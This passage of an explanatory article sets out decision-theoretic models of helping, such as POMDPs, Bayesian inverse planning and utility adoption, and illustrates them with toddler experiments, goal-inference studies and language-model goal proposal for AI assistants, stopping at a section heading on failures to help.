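# Computational models of helping and the design of AI assistants

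## What does it mean to treat helping as a decision problem?

Computational models of helping describe mathematically how a helper, human or machine, works out what another person, the recipient, is trying to do and acts for that person's benefit. Cognitive scientists use the models to explain why people help in some situations and not in others. Computer scientists use much the same mathematics to design assistants, from software that sorts email to robots for the home. Both groups treat helping as a decision under uncertainty. The helper has to choose an action without being able to see the recipient's goal, may not know what stands in the way, and must spend some time or effort on any action it takes.

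In the past, economists and psychologists who studied helping mostly asked why anyone would make sacrifices for somebody else. Decision models focus instead on how a person who wants to help works out what to do.

### The cabinet scene

*Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) describes a much-discussed example of helping. An adult carrying a stack of magazines bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet, with his hands too full to open them. Twelve children aged 18 months watched this, and some opened the doors for him. Twelve others watched a control version, in which the adult bumped into the same doors while lifting the magazines towards the top of the cabinet, and they opened the doors significantly less often. No child got a reward or praise for helping. Across the study's ten situations, 84% of the helping acts came in the first ten seconds,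 before the adult had looked at the child or said anything about his problem.

In *Deciding how to help*, the cognitive scientist Todd Gureckis (2021) listed the judgements the scene seems to demand. The child has to recognise that the adult needs help, determine that she can provide it, decide that nobody else will (there may be another adult in the room), infer his goal, and choose an action that serves it. The choice of action is difficult because she could open the doors, take some of the magazines from him, tell him to put them down first, or fetch another adult. For a toddler who cannot hold much, opening the doors probably takes the least effort.

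The toddler's helping may reflect less understanding than it appears to. Gureckis warned that the adult's grunt may amount to a request, that the child may be joining in what she thinks is a game, or that she may be copying what she has seen adults do for people with full hands. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, pointed out that the children had already had a chance to open the cabinet doors before the test. Upbringing also seems to matter. *Helping Infants to Help* (2026), a study of infants between 16 and 22 months old in the United Kingdom and in urban and rural Uganda, found more unprompted helping among infants whose mothers used more "assertive scaffolding". The control condition rules out the simplest explanation, that any bump against a door makes the child open it, but she may still have learned a fairly subtle habit. A decision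 model describes the problem the child faces, but it doesn't establish whether she solves it by anything like calculation.

### States, actions and a hidden goal

The basic tool is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

- a set of states of the world;
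- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward of each action in each state.

The adult's own problem fits this form. A state records where he is, where the magazines are and whether the doors are open. His actions include stepping forward, lifting the stack and putting it down. The transition function describes how actions change the state; for example, pushing the stack at closed doors leaves it outside. He receives a reward once the magazines are where he wants them and a small penalty for each movement. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually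 count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. This is roughly true of the adult but not of the child, because the reward depends on his goal, which she cannot see. Her problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. She sees the bump and has to guess at the intention. From one moment to the next she maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over whatever is hidden. She might begin at 50% that the magazines are going inside the cabinet and 50% that they are going on top. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a properly computed belief is a complete summary of the past, so no further detail about earlier actions or observations would improve her choice. They also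 stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Asking "Inside?" is therefore an action like any other, which takes time and gives her information.

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief after each observation. For a goal that stays fixed, it reads

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal),

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand sides, divided by their total, give the new probabilities. To use the rule the child needs P(action | goal), the chance that an adult with a given goal would do what this adult has just done. Most models supply it by assuming softmax choice: people pick better actions more often, but not always. In the version that Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) used in *Help or Hinder*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the long-run reward a person can expect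 after taking it. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best action. Ullman and colleagues set it to 2.

Suppose the adult can either move the stack forward at door height or raise it overhead, and the movement that suits his goal is worth one unit more to him than the other. With β = 2, he moves forward at door height with probability 0.88 if he wants the magazines inside, and 0.12 if he wants them on top. A child who started at 50–50 should be 88% sure after one bump that the magazines are going inside, and 98% sure after a second. With β = 0.5, which describes an adult who moves much less predictably, she should be only 62% sure after the first bump and 73% sure after the second. Researchers call this reasoning inverse planning because it runs the model of planning backwards, from the actions to the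 goal that would make them sensible.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) named the engineering counterpart of the child's problem the hidden-goal MDP. The assistant sees everything the person does, and only the goal is hidden. *NOPA* (2023), which describes a helper for household tasks, also treats the world as visible and the goal as hidden, and notes that earlier work on assistance commonly did the same. This simplification matters for the cabinet. If the doors might be locked, or the adult might not know that they open outwards, the obstacle is hidden as well as the goal. A POMDP can include such facts among the things the helper is unsure of, but a model that assumes a fully visible world leaves them out.

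### Counting another's reward as one's own

So far the child has beliefs and no reason to act on them. Ullman and colleagues supplied one by utility adoption, which means that the helper counts the recipient's rewards and costs as part of her own. In their formula,

helper's reward = ρ × (recipient's expected reward) − (cost of the helper's action).

The weight ρ measures how much the helper cares about the recipient relative to her own effort. In the simulated maze, a step counted as 1 unit of effort and standing still as 0.1, and the values of ρ considered ranged from 1 to 9.

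Suppose that in the cabinet scene, opening the doors takes the child 1 unit of effort. The adult gains 10 units if the magazines are going inside, but loses 4 if they are going on top, because the open doors get in his way. The child weights the adult's gain by ρ = 0.2, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If she thinks the two goals are equally likely, the adult's expected gain is 3, which is worth 0.6 to her. That is less than her effort, so she doesn't help. After one bump by the predictable adult (β = 2), the expected gain rises to 8.3, worth about 1.7 to her, and she opens the doors. With the unpredictable adult (β = 0.5), the weighted gain is still slightly less than her effort after one bump, so she acts only after the second. Her goodwill stays the same throughout, so she acts because her belief about his goal has changed. This calculation looks only one step ahead, whereas a full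 POMDP solution would also include the value of what she might learn by watching longer.

Gureckis's judgements all have a place in the calculation. Whether she can help is a matter of transition probabilities: would the doors open if she pulled? Whether anybody else will help belongs there too, since the transition function can include what other people are likely to do. If the second adult is already reaching for the handle, the magazines go in whether or not the child moves, and her effort buys nothing. (People who judge an act of help after the event also care about the difference it made, as Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (2026).)

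In the maze model of Ullman and colleagues, the helper has a good model of the recipient's plans, and it is a third party watching them both who is uncertain. A helper who is unsure of the goal has to weigh each possible goal by how likely she thinks it is. NOPA does this for a machine helper. Its reward is the probability that the current state of the world satisfies the person's goal, given what the person has done so far, minus a penalty for the helper's action. This is utility adoption with a weight of one and a very simple notion of what the recipient wants. *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) also combines goal inference and action planning in a single model of helping.

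When ρ is negative, the same formula produces hindering. An agent with a negative weight gains when the adult fails, and might go to some effort to hold the doors shut. This mainly captures spite. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, point out that people also get in each other's way when they want the same thing. A rival who needs the last free shelf may leave the adult worse off without caring whether he fails. In the formula, that rival would have a weight of zero and a separate goal.

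Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues define helping as an action that aims to raise the utility of another agent's action, either by cutting the recipient's costs or by increasing the reward. Their example of a mother who puts a scarf and hat on a child impatient to play in the snow exposes a gap in this definition. She frustrates what the child wants now for the sake of the child's welfare. The mathematics works with either one as the "reward", so someone has to decide whether the term refers to the recipient's current desires or to their welfare.

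Studies of adults' decisions provide some support for the formula's general form. *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* (2025) reports that a weighted sum of benefit and cost, plus a term for each person's general readiness to help, predicted whether people would help in everyday scenarios. This model matches utility adoption only loosely, because its benefit factor combined the helper's gains with the recipient's.

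### Helping and collaboration

Helping differs from collaboration in that the helper may have goals of her own. Osborn Popp and Gureckis (2024), in *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, distinguish the two by their reward functions. Collaborators generally work to maximise one shared goal. In helping, each agent has a separate reward function, and the helper puts effort into the other's goal, possibly to the detriment of her own.

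Collaborating and helping can require different actions. Two people who jointly want the magazines put away should keep their total effort low, even if one of them works harder than he would have alone. A helper who aims to make things easier for the adult should not make him work harder, even to lower the total. Assistance games, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), fall between the two. The person and the robot share a reward, as in collaboration, but it comes entirely from the person's objective, which only the person knows at the start.

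The boundary was less sharp in one of the projects from which this research grew, "Towards a computational cognitive science of helping" at New York University. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project, whose abstract opens with people who help each other towards "mutual goals". Gureckis's curriculum vitae lists him as leader and Weiji Ma as co-investigator, with dates of 2020 to 2023 and a budget of $650,000. The investigators planned to model both helping and teaching, use POMDP-style methods to derive the most efficient strategy for a helper, and compare people with that benchmark. They hoped the results would inform the design of teams of humans and machines. The NSF repository lists three papers under the award. One studies people who can help each other in a game, another studies how people arrange a space in order to teach, and the third studies how people gather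 information before they commit to a route.

### A chain of inferences or a single planning problem

Researchers who agree that helping is a decision can still disagree about what the decision involves. Bridgers and Gweon separate goal inference, which is working out what the recipient is trying to achieve, from what they call means inference. Means inference involves working out what is blocking the recipient, which action would remove the block, whether the helper is able and allowed to take that action, and whether it is worth the effort. The child's reasoning would run as follows: he wants the magazines inside; the closed doors stop him, since he has no free hand; opening the doors would solve the problem; I can open them, and it is not much trouble.

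Gureckis raised an alternative in which helping is one "unified" decision analysis. The helper uses a model of the world and of the other person's mind to plan actions that maximise a utility that includes the other person's. The planning has no separate diagnostic step. Opening the doors has the highest utility because it leads to the magazines ending up inside, while most other actions leave them outside. The helper never explicitly concludes that the closed doors are the obstacle, although anyone who inspected the transition function could find that there.

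He also suspected that the difference might be smaller than it first seems, and the theory of POMDPs partly supports him. Kaelbling and colleagues divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. This is already a short chain, and it loses no information because the estimator passes the whole distribution to the policy. A chain does lose information when a component passes on only its best guess. Suppose the child is 60% sure that the magazines are going inside, and that opening the doors would be worth 10 to the adult if she is right but −20 if she is wrong, because the stack would fall. A chain that passes on only "inside" will calculate a gain of 10 and open the doors. The expected value over both goals is 6 − 8 = −2, so the child would do better to wait or ask.

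*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) shows this contrast between two AI assistants in a puzzle game of doors, keys and gems. One repeatedly took the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the goals it considered possible and weighted by their probability. The other drew a single goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and followed the best plan for that goal. When the most efficient route to the likeliest goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, the averaging assistant kept both reachable, and the single-goal assistant was less safe. This advantage depended on accurate goal inference. In the one problem in this set where the inference was inaccurate, the averaging assistant failed, while the single-goal assistant sometimes drew the right goal by chance.

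The most useful difference between the two accounts is in how they explain a failure to help. If helping is a chain, a child who does nothing has stuck at a particular link. A researcher who repairs that link, for example by letting the child practise with the doors, should see help appear without any change in how well the child reads the goal. Bridgers and Gweon interpret the toddler experiments this way, noting that in some tasks the goal looked obvious and the children still did not help, perhaps because they were unsure how to. They add that a child who does not help may have both the motive and the understanding.

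If helping is a single planning problem, a failure to help need not come from any one step. A helper who is moderately unsure of the goal, moderately unsure of her own ability and mildly reluctant to get up can be right to do nothing. A small change in any of these factors should then be enough to change her decision, and the factors should trade off, so that a large enough benefit to the recipient makes up for a doubtful goal. A planner of this kind should also hedge by preferring actions that do some good under several possible goals, whereas a helper who follows a strict chain of steps would commit to one goal. Rates of helping in separate tasks cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both allow for a child who doesn't help. An experiment that held the most likely goal fixed and varied only the harm of acting on the wrong one would come closer. The change should affect a planner's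 decision, but not that of a helper who passes only her best guess about the goal to the next step.

One argument for the chain is that nobody can solve the single problem exactly except in small cases. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the optimal action in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a certain outcome. Computer scientists believe that solving such problems takes time that grows exponentially with their size. Neither a toddler who acts within five seconds nor a practical machine is doing that computation. A limited mind may instead approximate the ideal plan through a sequence of inferences that each take little computation. The planning problem would then define good help, and the chain would describe how people get close to it. People's mistakes would be the best evidence of where they take shortcuts.

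### Why the structure may matter for AI assistants

Developers can also make AI assistants helpful by training them to imitate replies that people found helpful, or to produce replies that win approval. Neither method requires the system to represent what the person is trying to achieve or what is in the way. A decision model represents both explicitly, along with how bad a mistake would be. In the example of the falling stack, a designer could see that the helper was 60% sure and that an error carried a penalty of 20, and so understand why it asked a question.

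This claim is only about what the methods require. A system trained by imitation might still come to track people's goals, because doing so improves its predictions. An explicit model can also be wrong. If the designer leaves the true goal off the list, its prior probability is zero, and under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence will raise it. The model also needs an account of how people choose, and softmax with one parameter is a crude one. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), an article by cognitive scientists for engineers, describes colleagues who ask for the latest model of human behaviour in a form they can plug into a control system, and learn that none exists.

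Whether explicit goals and obstacles make for better assistants therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the toddler studies suggest which situations to test. In familiar situations, a helper that copies and a helper that infers will do the same thing. They should act differently when the same visible behaviour goes with different goals. For example, one man might bump into a cabinet he wants to open, and another might bump into it on the way to the top shelf.

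## How much can a helper learn about a goal from a few actions?

A helper who can only watch has to treat each action as evidence about the goal. In inverse planning, as in the cabinet scene, the helper lists the goals the recipient might have and multiplies the prior probability of each by the probability that a person with that goal would act as observed. The helper then rescales the products to add up to 1 and uses them as the priors for the next action.

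Suppose a woman stands in her kitchen, halfway between the kettle on her left and the fridge on her right. A helper thinks she wants either tea or a snack, and gives each a probability of 0.50. She steps to the left. If she wants tea, that step is worth 1 more to her than a step to the right, and if she wants a snack, it is worth 1 less. With the softmax parameter β set to 1, she would step left with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73 if she wanted tea, and 0.27 if she wanted a snack. The helper multiplies these by the priors to get 0.365 and 0.135, then divides the first by their total to get a probability of 0.73 that she wants tea. A second step left raises it to 0.88.

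As with the man at the cabinet, the same steps are much weaker evidence if the woman moves erratically. Each step left multiplies the odds of tea against a snack by e^β, which is 2.7 when β is 1 but only 1.2 when β is 0.2. When β is 0.2, the first step raises the helper's belief in tea to 0.55, and it takes ten steps in a row to reach 0.88. The helper's conclusion therefore depends on how rational it assumes she is, as well as on its prior belief.

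| Helper's assumptions | Belief in tea at the start | After 1 step left | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| β is 1 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| β = 1, but she rarely drinks tea | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

A helper that doesn't know how reliable the person is can treat β as one more unknown, as in the third row. This protects the helper from overconfidence, but it learns more slowly than one that correctly assumes she is reliable. Psychologists often choose the value of β that brings a model's conclusions closest to those of human observers. A β chosen this way measures the observers' beliefs about how reliable other people are, which may be wrong.

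### Beliefs and subgoals

The woman in the example knows where the kettle is, but many people who need help don't know where things are, and a helper who overlooks this will misread them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied this problem with short animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one, the student sees a Korean truck nearby, walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appeared. A helper who assumed that he knew where all the trucks were could not explain why he walked around the building and came back.

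The model of Baker and colleagues assumes that the student sees only what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs and then plans an efficient route. An observer works backwards from the student's actions to infer his desires and beliefs together. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version where the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A version that ignored the effort of walking correlated about as poorly.

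A simpler model used no mental states, only cues such as whether the student was moving towards a truck. It predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did (0.77), but it was the worst of the four models at predicting desires (0.62). It also needed ten separately fitted weights. In a second experiment, people had to work out where three food carts were from the path of someone who could see them, and the simpler model reached only 0.61 against the full model's 0.91. The argument for the full model is that it covers all these judgements with one set of principles.

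These correlations show how people interpret behaviour, but not whether they do so correctly, because the student was a triangle on a screen with no real desires. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the analysis because the paths did not fit a rational agent. Real recipients sometimes take such paths, and a helper has to respond to them.

People also pursue several things at once. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, showed 29 adults the paths of workers in a simulated warehouse, who collected items from a list on the way to a delivery point. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps. For each job, participants saw eight paths and were asked how many lists there were and what was on them. A detour to reach an item is strong evidence that the worker needed it. An item on the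 shortest route is weak evidence, because the worker might have passed it anyway, but the evidence can become strong if many workers pass the same item. If half of the shortest routes to a destination went past an item, the chance that eight workers would all pass it by coincidence would be 1 in 256.

Participants seem to have reasoned this way. Their answers correlated at 0.973 with a Bayesian model that pooled the eight paths, and at 0.644 with a version that interpreted each path separately.

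Nakahashi and colleagues then built a "Worker-Helper" task to test whether a helper could use the same inference. The helper program first learned the item lists from earlier deliveries. It then watched the beginning of a new delivery and went to fetch an item once it was sure enough that the worker needed it. Each delivery earned 100 points, and each step the worker took subtracted 2. After learning from only a few deliveries, the program did almost as well as a helper that knew the true lists. However, the worker was also a program, which always took the best route and adjusted its plan when it saw which item the helper had chosen. A few actions can therefore reveal a lot to a helper that already knows the job, at least when the worker never hesitates or makes a mistake.

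### Forty-eight goals and one move

In a study by Kumar and Steyvers, people played both the helper and the recipient. Eighty pairs each played ten rounds of an online game on a board with three rooms, each split in half. The rooms held ten red, blue and green blocks, and some blocks covered others. In every round the recipient received a secret goal from a set of 48. The goals were of five types: moving all blocks of one colour to a certain room, covering them, uncovering them, clearing a room or filling one. The recipient moved one block per turn. The helper, who did not know the goal, could move a block or pass.

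Kumar and Steyvers scored each move by how it changed the minimum number of moves needed to reach the goal. A useful move lowers this number, a harmful one raises it, and an inconsequential one leaves it unchanged. Suppose the goal is to get all the blue blocks into room C. The recipient could carry a blue block from A1 to C1, or lift a green block off a blue one in B2 and put it in B1. Both moves are useful and bring the goal equally close, but carrying the blue block is compatible with 6 of the 48 goals, while moving the green one is compatible with 12.

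If all the compatible goals were equally likely, the helper would give the true one a probability of 17% after seeing the blue block move, and 8% after seeing the green one move. Even the blue move, which rules out 42 goals, leaves the helper more likely to be wrong than right. In a softmax model, the remaining goals would not be exactly equally likely. When only a few moves advance a goal, a recipient with that goal is more likely to choose each of them, so seeing one of those moves raises the goal's probability more.

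Recipients tended to open with moves that revealed a lot about their goal, although nobody had asked them to demonstrate anything. Kumar and Steyvers ranked the useful first moves by how many goals each would serve, and the moves people chose served fewer goals than useful moves picked at random. Recipients may have been thinking of the helper, and a model that assumes they were predicted their first moves better than a model that assumes they only wanted to make progress. But they may also have moved directly towards the goal because that was the most obvious thing to do, and a direct move is often the most revealing.

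Helpers were cautious. They passed on more than 40% of their first turns and on about a quarter of turns overall. The simplest model of a helper cannot explain this. It works out the probability of each goal, calculates the expected usefulness of every move and usually picks a good one. Because passing counts as zero, almost any promising move beats it. Kumar and Steyvers therefore added a "careful helper", who looks at the gap d between the probabilities of the two likeliest goals and passes according to the rule

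p(pass) ∝ ln[(1 − αd) / (αd)],

where α is a parameter that scales the gap. With α = 1, the right-hand side is 2.2 when the gap is 0.1 and 0.8 when it is 0.3. It reaches zero at a gap of 0.5 and turns negative after that, so it needs a floor before it can work as a probability. In one illustration, after the blue block had moved, the careful helper passed with probability 0.976 and the simple helper with probability 0.001. When fitted to each participant's first moves, the careful model also reproduced the helpers' preference for passing.

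This is modest support for the rule, because Kumar and Steyvers added it to explain passing. They fitted the models only to first moves, so the rest of the game could provide a stricter test. They also point out that helpers may have been unsure which goals were possible. A helper who has never seen the list of 48 might pass to find out what sort of game this is. If so, passing should become rarer over the ten rounds as helpers become familiar with the types of goal.

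The rule also ignores what the available moves would achieve. Once the recipient has carried a blue block from A1 to C1, carrying another from A2 to C1 would advance at least three of the six remaining goals: blue blocks to C, blue blocks to C1, and clearing room A. A helper who weighed all the possible goals might make that move at once, without knowing which was right. The careful helper would probably pass, because the leading goals are still close in probability.

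### Shared first steps and missing observations

Different goals often call for the same first actions. If the toaster stood next to the kettle, a step to the left would be equally likely whether the woman wanted tea or toast, so seeing it would not change the helper's belief about which she wanted, however rational she was. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot computes, for each state, how much the actions expected under different goals differ. The more they differ, the more the robot can learn from the person's action.

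A person's actions can fit several goals for most of a task. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a cook preparing one of 30 recipes, many of which shared ingredients and steps. On average, a system that saw only the cook's actions first guessed the right recipe 23% of the way through and made its last wrong guess at 77%. A helper that followed these guesses could have started on the right recipe and then switched to a wrong one.

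When several goals share the same first steps, the best approach is to use prior knowledge. If the woman has tea every afternoon, the helper can favour tea over toast before she moves, but it will be slower to recognise her goal on unusual days. In the last row of the table, a helper that expects a snack nine times out of ten needs three steps towards the kettle before it considers tea more likely. A robot could also steer the person towards a situation in which the goals call for different actions, but it would then be using some of its own actions to learn instead of help, and might inconvenience the person.

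Helpers also miss some of a person's actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of missing actions on standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They showed each system between 10% and 100% of an agent's actions, with the rest removed at random, and asked it to choose from about 14 candidate goals. As a baseline, they used a conventional method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. The method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have appeared so far. The true goal was among the baseline's top choices 45% of the time with a tenth of the actions visible, 69% with half of them and 99% with all of them.

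Landmarks are useful when the helper has missed some actions, because a single telling action can identify a goal even if the helper saw nothing before it. But they depend on a correct description of the task, including every way of achieving each goal. If the woman can make tea with a microwave, filling the kettle isn't a landmark. Inverse planning can also handle gaps by assuming that she acted sensibly while unobserved, but its conclusions about what she did during that time depend entirely on that assumption.

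### A goal that is not on the list

Now suppose that the woman is going to wash her hands at a sink beside the kettle. The helper considers only tea and a snack as possible goals, so those two share all the probability. After two steps, it assigns tea a probability of 88%. Another step left makes the error worse by raising that probability to 95%.

As a precaution, a helper can reserve some probability for "something else", but this option becomes more probable only when all the listed goals fit the person's actions badly. Suppose the helper gives it 10% at the start and assumes that a person with an unknown goal is equally likely to step left or right. After two steps left, its probability falls to 8%, because tea explains the steps better even though it is the wrong goal.

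The better reply is to add possible goals while watching, which people seem to do without much trouble. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess which English word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scene. Participants typed in their guesses and could add or remove some as the stacking went on.

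The model in this study combines quick guessing with inverse planning. At each step, it uses the statistics of English spelling to propose a few words that would complete a fragment on the table. It then weights each word by how well it explains all the moves so far, correcting for how readily the guessing process produces that word, and drops the unlikely ones. For example, if "ink" is on the table, one of its guesses is "pink". If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" is still a natural completion of "ink", but stacking the T there would be a poor way to spell it, so the model discards that guess.

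The overlap between the model's guesses and people's was 0.33 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical. Inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and guessing without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The margins are small, but the version that tracked only two hypotheses at a time matched people best. It also made some of the same mistakes as people. In one scene designed to mislead, both it and the participants kept guessing "atom" and "custom" after the evidence had made those words unlikely.

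A helper that considers goals only as they come to mind does far less calculation, but it assigns no probability to a goal it hasn't thought of. It can therefore miss a rare goal that explains the behaviour perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included words such as "chump" and "banish" for this reason.

### Language models that propose goals

Spelling statistics can suggest words, but a helper in a kitchen needs a list of things someone might want to do there. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 generate this list with large language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about ordinary activities.

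Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built such a system for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model receives a description of the scene and a history of the goals already completed or rejected, and proposes goals such as opening the oven. The system collects many proposals, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops once goals proposed only once make up no more than 5% of the proposals. Goals proposed more often get a higher prior. A goal then becomes more probable when the person pushes the joystick in the direction that goal would require. If the person's movements point away from every goal on the list, the robot hands back full control, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next round of proposals.

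Twelve people tried the system, and 11 preferred it to plain joystick control and to two other forms of assistance. The participants spent less time working the joystick, but they finished about as many tasks as with the joystick alone and took about as long. A weakness of the rule for ending the search is that it measures whether the language model has stopped producing new goals, not whether the list covers what this person might want. The system discards an unusual goal that comes up only once.

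The cooking system of Ghose and colleagues also uses what the person has said. The simulated cook states preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and a language model proposes dishes that fit both the preferences and the actions so far, dropping those that no longer fit. Across 967 simulated trials, the right recipe was among the system's top three guesses at 98% of steps, but was its first guess at only 58%. With actions alone, the figures were 87% and 50%. Language models were therefore much better at narrowing the options to a few dishes than at identifying the one the cook had in mind. When the system could ask questions, its first guess was right 75% to 79% of the time after about two questions per meal.

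Knowing how people carry out each recipe helped the system a lot. When Ghose and colleagues gave it the list of 30 recipes, with 10,000 example sequences of actions for each, and let it ask questions, its first guess was right at 95% of steps. Few designers will have such data for somebody's home. The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes. The test with a real robot consisted of three trials, and each step took 12 to 14 seconds of computation.

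*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models infer goals from real video. The researchers recorded 348 people wearing camera glasses as they acted out everyday scenes, such as sorting recycling and wondering whether an item belonged in the bin. The clips last about half a minute on average. Given four similar goals to choose from, people picked the right one 93% of the time and the best model 84%. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions correctly across the whole collection, but scored only 55% for relevance when it had to come up with the goal itself. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the absolute figures are out of date, but the gap shows that multiple-choice tests can overstate how well a model infers goals.

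A language model can also do another part of inverse planning, estimating how likely each goal makes the observed behaviour. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot uses a language model to predict what its human partner would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what the partner did. Designers then don't have to write a reward function for every goal. But the comparison is only useful if the model revises its estimate of the partner's goal in response to the evidence.

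Some models are poor at inferring a goal from actions. In the study by Gusmão and colleagues, GPT-4o had the true goal among its top choices 44% of the time when it saw a tenth of the actions, and 45% when it saw all of them. It was relying on what usually happens in such puzzles. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, improved from 47% to 79%. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B did best, going from 67% to 97%, although naming almost five goals at a time raised its early score. The models were often overconfident when they had seen few actions, and they gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list. The test may have understated their ability, because it required them to give scores before explaining their reasoning and didn't tell them that the record of actions had gaps. Some models interpreted the gaps as the agent having done something impossible.

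These models are older, and newer ones may well have overcome the problem. The method is still useful because it checks whether a system's accuracy rises as it gets more evidence. For a system that fails this check, the approach used by Fu and colleagues looks safer, in which the language model suggests goals and an explicit calculation weighs them.

### What people want and how badly they plan

Even a helper that has a complete list of goals and sees everything the person does can't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. In the kitchen example, this happens if β can be −1 as well as 1. A woman with β = −1 usually picks the worse option, so if she wants a snack, she steps towards the kettle with probability 0.73, exactly as a woman with β = 1 does if she wants tea. A helper that starts with all four combinations of goal and β equally likely will therefore keep the probability of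 tea at 0.50, however many steps it sees.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Watching for longer cannot help, because the paper assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly. A helper that must then act without knowing the reward function risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

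Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour need not be the right one. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, then the opposite planner with the opposite reward function explains it equally well, and takes hardly any longer to describe. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the woman wants nothing and merely happens to behave as she does, or that she values each movement for its own sake. A realistic account would have to specify her biases and how strong they are, which takes a lot of information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point without proving it, but it is hard to doubt.

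Watching someone in more varied situations solves a milder form of the problem. If the helper can't tell whether the woman goes left for the tea or for the sunny window, it can wait for a day when the kettle is somewhere else. This works as long as she plans well. But more observations can't distinguish her from someone who has the opposite goals and always picks the worst plan for achieving them, because both would behave identically in every kitchen. Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the helper has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

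The best reply is to assume something about how people choose, such as softmax choice with a positive β. Human observers must share other assumptions too, since they often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being foolish. Such assumptions carry little risk in everyday help, because nobody seriously believes that the woman walking to the kettle wants a snack and is choosing actions that keep her from getting one.

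The problem gets worse when people repeat the same mistake. Under softmax, errors are random, so they should cancel out over time. If the woman has resolved to stop snacking but goes to the fridge every evening, the helper will become surer each evening that she wants a snack. Researchers can build a particular weakness into the model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate pleasures, but they have to decide that it is a weakness, and they can't determine that from behaviour alone. People don't always agree on this either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

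A language model that predicts what someone would do under each goal also relies on such assumptions, learned from what people have written about one another. These may be more realistic than softmax with a single parameter, β, but they are harder to inspect, because there is no β that a designer could look up or change to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

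## How can a helper work out what is stopping someone?

A helper who knows someone's goal may still not know how to help. If the woman in the kitchen wants tea and isn't getting any, the kettle may be broken, she may be too weak to lift it, or she may be looking for the tea in the wrong cupboard. Each problem calls for different help. Working out which problem she has is called means inference, and Bridgers and Gweon think it is often the harder part of helping. People who need help usually know what they want and can say so, but if they also knew what was wrong, many would have fixed it already.

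### Ten ways to fail

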